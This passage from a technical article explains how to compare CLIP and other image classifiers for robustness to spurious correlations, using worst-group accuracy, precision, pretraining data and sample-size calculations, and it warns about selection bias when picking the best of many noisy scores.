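The rule also works for the four CLIP models on Waterbirds. If nobody had recorded the backgrounds, a developer could still compare the models' accuracies on the worse of the two classes, which are 73.9% for ViT-L/14, 68.5% for ViT-B/16, 61.5% for ViT-B/32 and 55.1% for ViT-H/14. The developer would choose ViT-L/14, which also has the best worst-group accuracy. But its 73.9%, for landbirds, greatly overstates that worst-group accuracy because it combines 95% on land with 53% on water. Worst-class accuracy can help a developer choose a model when group labels are missing,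 but it can't show that the model is good enough.

### More detections, more false alarms

Worst-group accuracy ignores precision, the share of the images assigned to a class that really belong there. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy on the worse class | Precision for disease | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
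| Model A | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Model B has much better worst-class accuracy and finds 30 more patients, but half of its positive results are wrong. That may be acceptable if a false positive leads only to a second scan, but not if it leads to surgery.

Yang and colleagues found this conflict in practice. On the CelebA celebrity portraits, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% and a worst-class precision of 76.4%. DFR, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data, raised worst-group accuracy to 90.4% but lowered worst-class precision to 63.2%. It also raised calibration error from 3.3% to 8.9%.

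They call the conflict fundamental, but their own Waterbirds results contradict this: DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-class precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. A model that stops relying on the background can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, while one that only predicts the rare class more often produces more false alarms. Developers should therefore report precision next to worst-group accuracy, because it helps distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

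### What the starting weights contribute

Many users will fine-tune whatever the developer releases, so the robustness of the fine-tuned model matters as well. Yang and colleagues compared starting weights for one architecture, ViT-B, on Waterbirds, CheXpert and NICO++, a set of objects in different surroundings. They used three training methods: ordinary fine-tuning, DFR, and JTT, which trains a model once and then again with extra weight on its mistakes. These are the results without group labels:

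| Starting weights | Data behind them | Waterbirds worst group, ordinary fine-tuning | Waterbirds worst group, DFR | Mean of all nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 400 million captioned images | 26.5% | 77.4% | 48.0% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 2.3 billion captioned images | 45.2% | 78.4% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet-1K, labelled | 1.2 million images | 49.4% | 81.2% | 49.8% |
| DINO, the same images without labels | 1.2 million images | 63.9% | 90.0% | 58.0% |
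| ImageNet-21K, labelled | 14 million images | 69.9% | 88.9% | 62.1% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion images with hashtags | 82.7% | 88.6% | 65.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining data improve worst-group accuracy. The three supervised rows (ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K and SWAG) support this, but the CLIP rows add little support. LAION-2B is almost six times the size of OpenAI's collection, but the model trained on it has a mean score only 1.8 points higher. Both CLIP models also do worse than the ImageNet-21K model, which was pretrained on 14 million labelled images, so the amount of data can't fully explain the scores.

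The comparison may be unfair to CLIP. The published search ranges for learning rates cover ResNets but have no separate entry for vision transformers, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects a fine-tuned CLIP model's robustness. DFR, which retrains only the last layer after ordinary fine-tuning, brings the two CLIP models to within a point of each other, so much of the difference between them seems to lie in that layer.

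Even the order of the two CLIP models is uncertain. When the researchers used group labels to choose among training runs, ordinary fine-tuning gave 40.4% with OpenAI's weights and 39.6% with LAION's, which had previously led by 19 points. Only the choice of run had changed, because ordinary fine-tuning itself doesn't use group labels.

Miller and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data can matter more for some tasks than for others. On FMoW, starting from ImageNet weights made models more accurate but left them on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, it put them on a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's photographs show objects from many angles, which would help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above. If they are right, a developer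 should ask whether the pretraining images include the kind of variation that users will meet. Because this is still a conjecture, the finalists need testing after fine-tuning, whatever data they were trained on.

### A procedure for choosing

The evidence so far suggests the following steps:

1. **Fix the system.** Decide on the classes, the prompts, the image resolution and any adaptation. Use the product's own prompts, or give every candidate the same amount of prompt tuning.
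2. **Choose Z, α and a maximum acceptable error before seeing any scores.** Also write down the smallest difference between models that would matter.
3. **Run every candidate on the same images.** Record whether each candidate gets each image right, and compute intervals for the differences between models.
4. **Compare by error rate, then by calibrated cross-entropy.** For the second, tune each candidate's temperature on separate images first.
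5. **Repeat the test after fine-tuning** if users will fine-tune the model. Give each finalist the same range of learning rates and several training runs.
6. **Measure the winner once more on new images.**

Developers should be free to reject all the candidates, because a rule that always picks the best of four will pick one even if all four are unusable.

### The four models again

Peng and colleagues published accuracy on every group, so we can apply much of this procedure to their four models. Suppose that a developer wants to sort birds using the same 80 prompts, takes class and background as Z, and can accept an error rate of at most 20%. The smallest groups, waterbirds on either background, each make up 11% of the images, so α = 0.11. This is W_α calculated from error rates, with some other values of α for comparison:

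| α | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 35.1% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 0.50 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 35.7% |
| 0.20 | 65.5% | 43.3% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.11 | 65.5% | 49.1% | 47.5% | 58.7% |

The model with the lowest worst-case error depends on α. It is ViT-L/14 when α is below about 0.13, ViT-B/16 between 0.13 and 0.29, and ViT-H/14 above that. α has to be chosen before looking at the table, because someone who had already seen the results could find a respectable reason for choosing any of the three.

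At the chosen α of 0.11, ViT-L/14 leads ViT-B/16 by 1.6 points. The 95% interval for that difference is about −2.8 to 6.0 points, so the two are effectively tied. Testing both models on the same images doesn't narrow this interval much, because their worst groups contain different images (landbirds on water for one and waterbirds on land for the other). The other two models are clearly worse. None of the four is close to meeting the 20% limit, so the developer shouldn't release any of them for this task as they stand.

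Calibrated cross-entropy requires the models' probabilities, which accuracies alone don't provide, so this comparison has to stop at error rates.

The next step is to adapt the models and test them again. Peng and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't change CLIP's weights. The correction uses the similarity between each image patch and the class prompts to split the image vector into an object part and a background part. It then combines the object part with many other backgrounds, averages the resulting class scores, and subtracts the score each background gets without an object. The substitute backgrounds can come from scene photographs, other test images or written descriptions.

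| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene photographs | 79.2% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 63.4% |
| Other test images | 71.8% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Written descriptions | 65.7% | 67.1% | 80.8% | 68.4% |

ViT-L/14 now comes first in every row and stays within the 20% limit. The second-place model is different in each row, so a developer can't assume that one correction helps all candidates equally. With backgrounds from other test images, ViT-L/14 also beats ViT-B/16 in all four groups, so it wins their earlier tie for any value of α.

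Those numbers still need confirmation, because the correction has several settings, and one of them, the number of substitute backgrounds, varied from 90 to 270 between models. A developer should choose these settings on validation images and then measure ViT-L/14 on images not used for that choice.

### How many images the comparison needs

Small groups make these comparisons difficult. In the satellite experiment, CLIP and DenseNet ERM were right on 38% and 33% of later African images. Suppose that we want a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. If each model gets its own independent sample of n images, we need

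$$n=\frac{4\,(0.38\times0.62+0.33\times0.67)}{(0.38-0.33)^2}\approx 730$$

images per model. If they have to come from the worst 5% of the data, the full validation set needs about 14,600 images. Halving the gap between the models roughly quadruples both numbers.

Even with 730 images, the measured gap will be less than two standard errors about half the time if the true gap is 5 points, because chance lowers the measurement as often as it raises it. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about 1,470 images per model.

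Testing both models on the same images greatly reduces the number of images needed to compare them. Only images that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. If q is the share of such images and d is the difference in accuracy, the variance of the measured difference over n shared images is (q − d²)/n. With q = 0.20 and d = 0.05, the difference equals two standard errors at about 320 images. Closely related models, such as two checkpoints from one training run, usually disagree less often, so even fewer images are needed to detect the same difference.

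The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Ten photographs from one kitchen have the same lighting and camera, so they provide less information than ten photographs from ten kitchens. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar data varied far more between models when the test sets were built from many altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. Developers should therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole households, hospitals or locations instead of single images.

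Fine-tuning adds another source of random variation. With ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.7 points in worst-group accuracy over three training runs with identical settings. More test images can't reduce that variation, so a five-point lead from one run of each model is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

### The best of many noisy scores

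The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 35% on the group that matters, and that the developer tests each on 730 independent images. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 38%. This excess of about 3 points is due entirely to luck, and it is more than half of the gap between DenseNet ERM and CLIP in Africa. The effect is smaller but still present when all the checkpoints are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

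A developer can easily have more than 20 candidates without noticing. With WiSE-FT, one pair of models gives 11 candidates if the developer tries mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Trying each of these with five sets of prompts gives 55. Trying several versions of Z or several values of α and keeping the most favourable has the same effect.

Taking the lowest of many group scores creates the opposite error. NICO++ has 60 classes and six surroundings, or 360 possible groups, with about 50 test images each. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on every group would typically score about 62% on its apparent worst group. Many published worst-group scores for NICO++ are exactly 33.3%, 40.0% or 50.0%, which suggests some groups have only a few test images. A larger α reduces this problem.

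The two errors don't reliably cancel out, so the developer shouldn't publish the score that won the comparison. Yang and colleagues dealt with this partly by choosing the best of 16 random settings for each training method and then retraining with three different random seeds. For a finished checkpoint, the equivalent is a second set of images that nobody has used to choose prompts, mixing weights or models. The developer should test the winner on it once, along with the model it would replace. If the new score is disappointing and the developer tries the runner-up on the same images, they become selection data too, and the next confirmation will need fresh ones.
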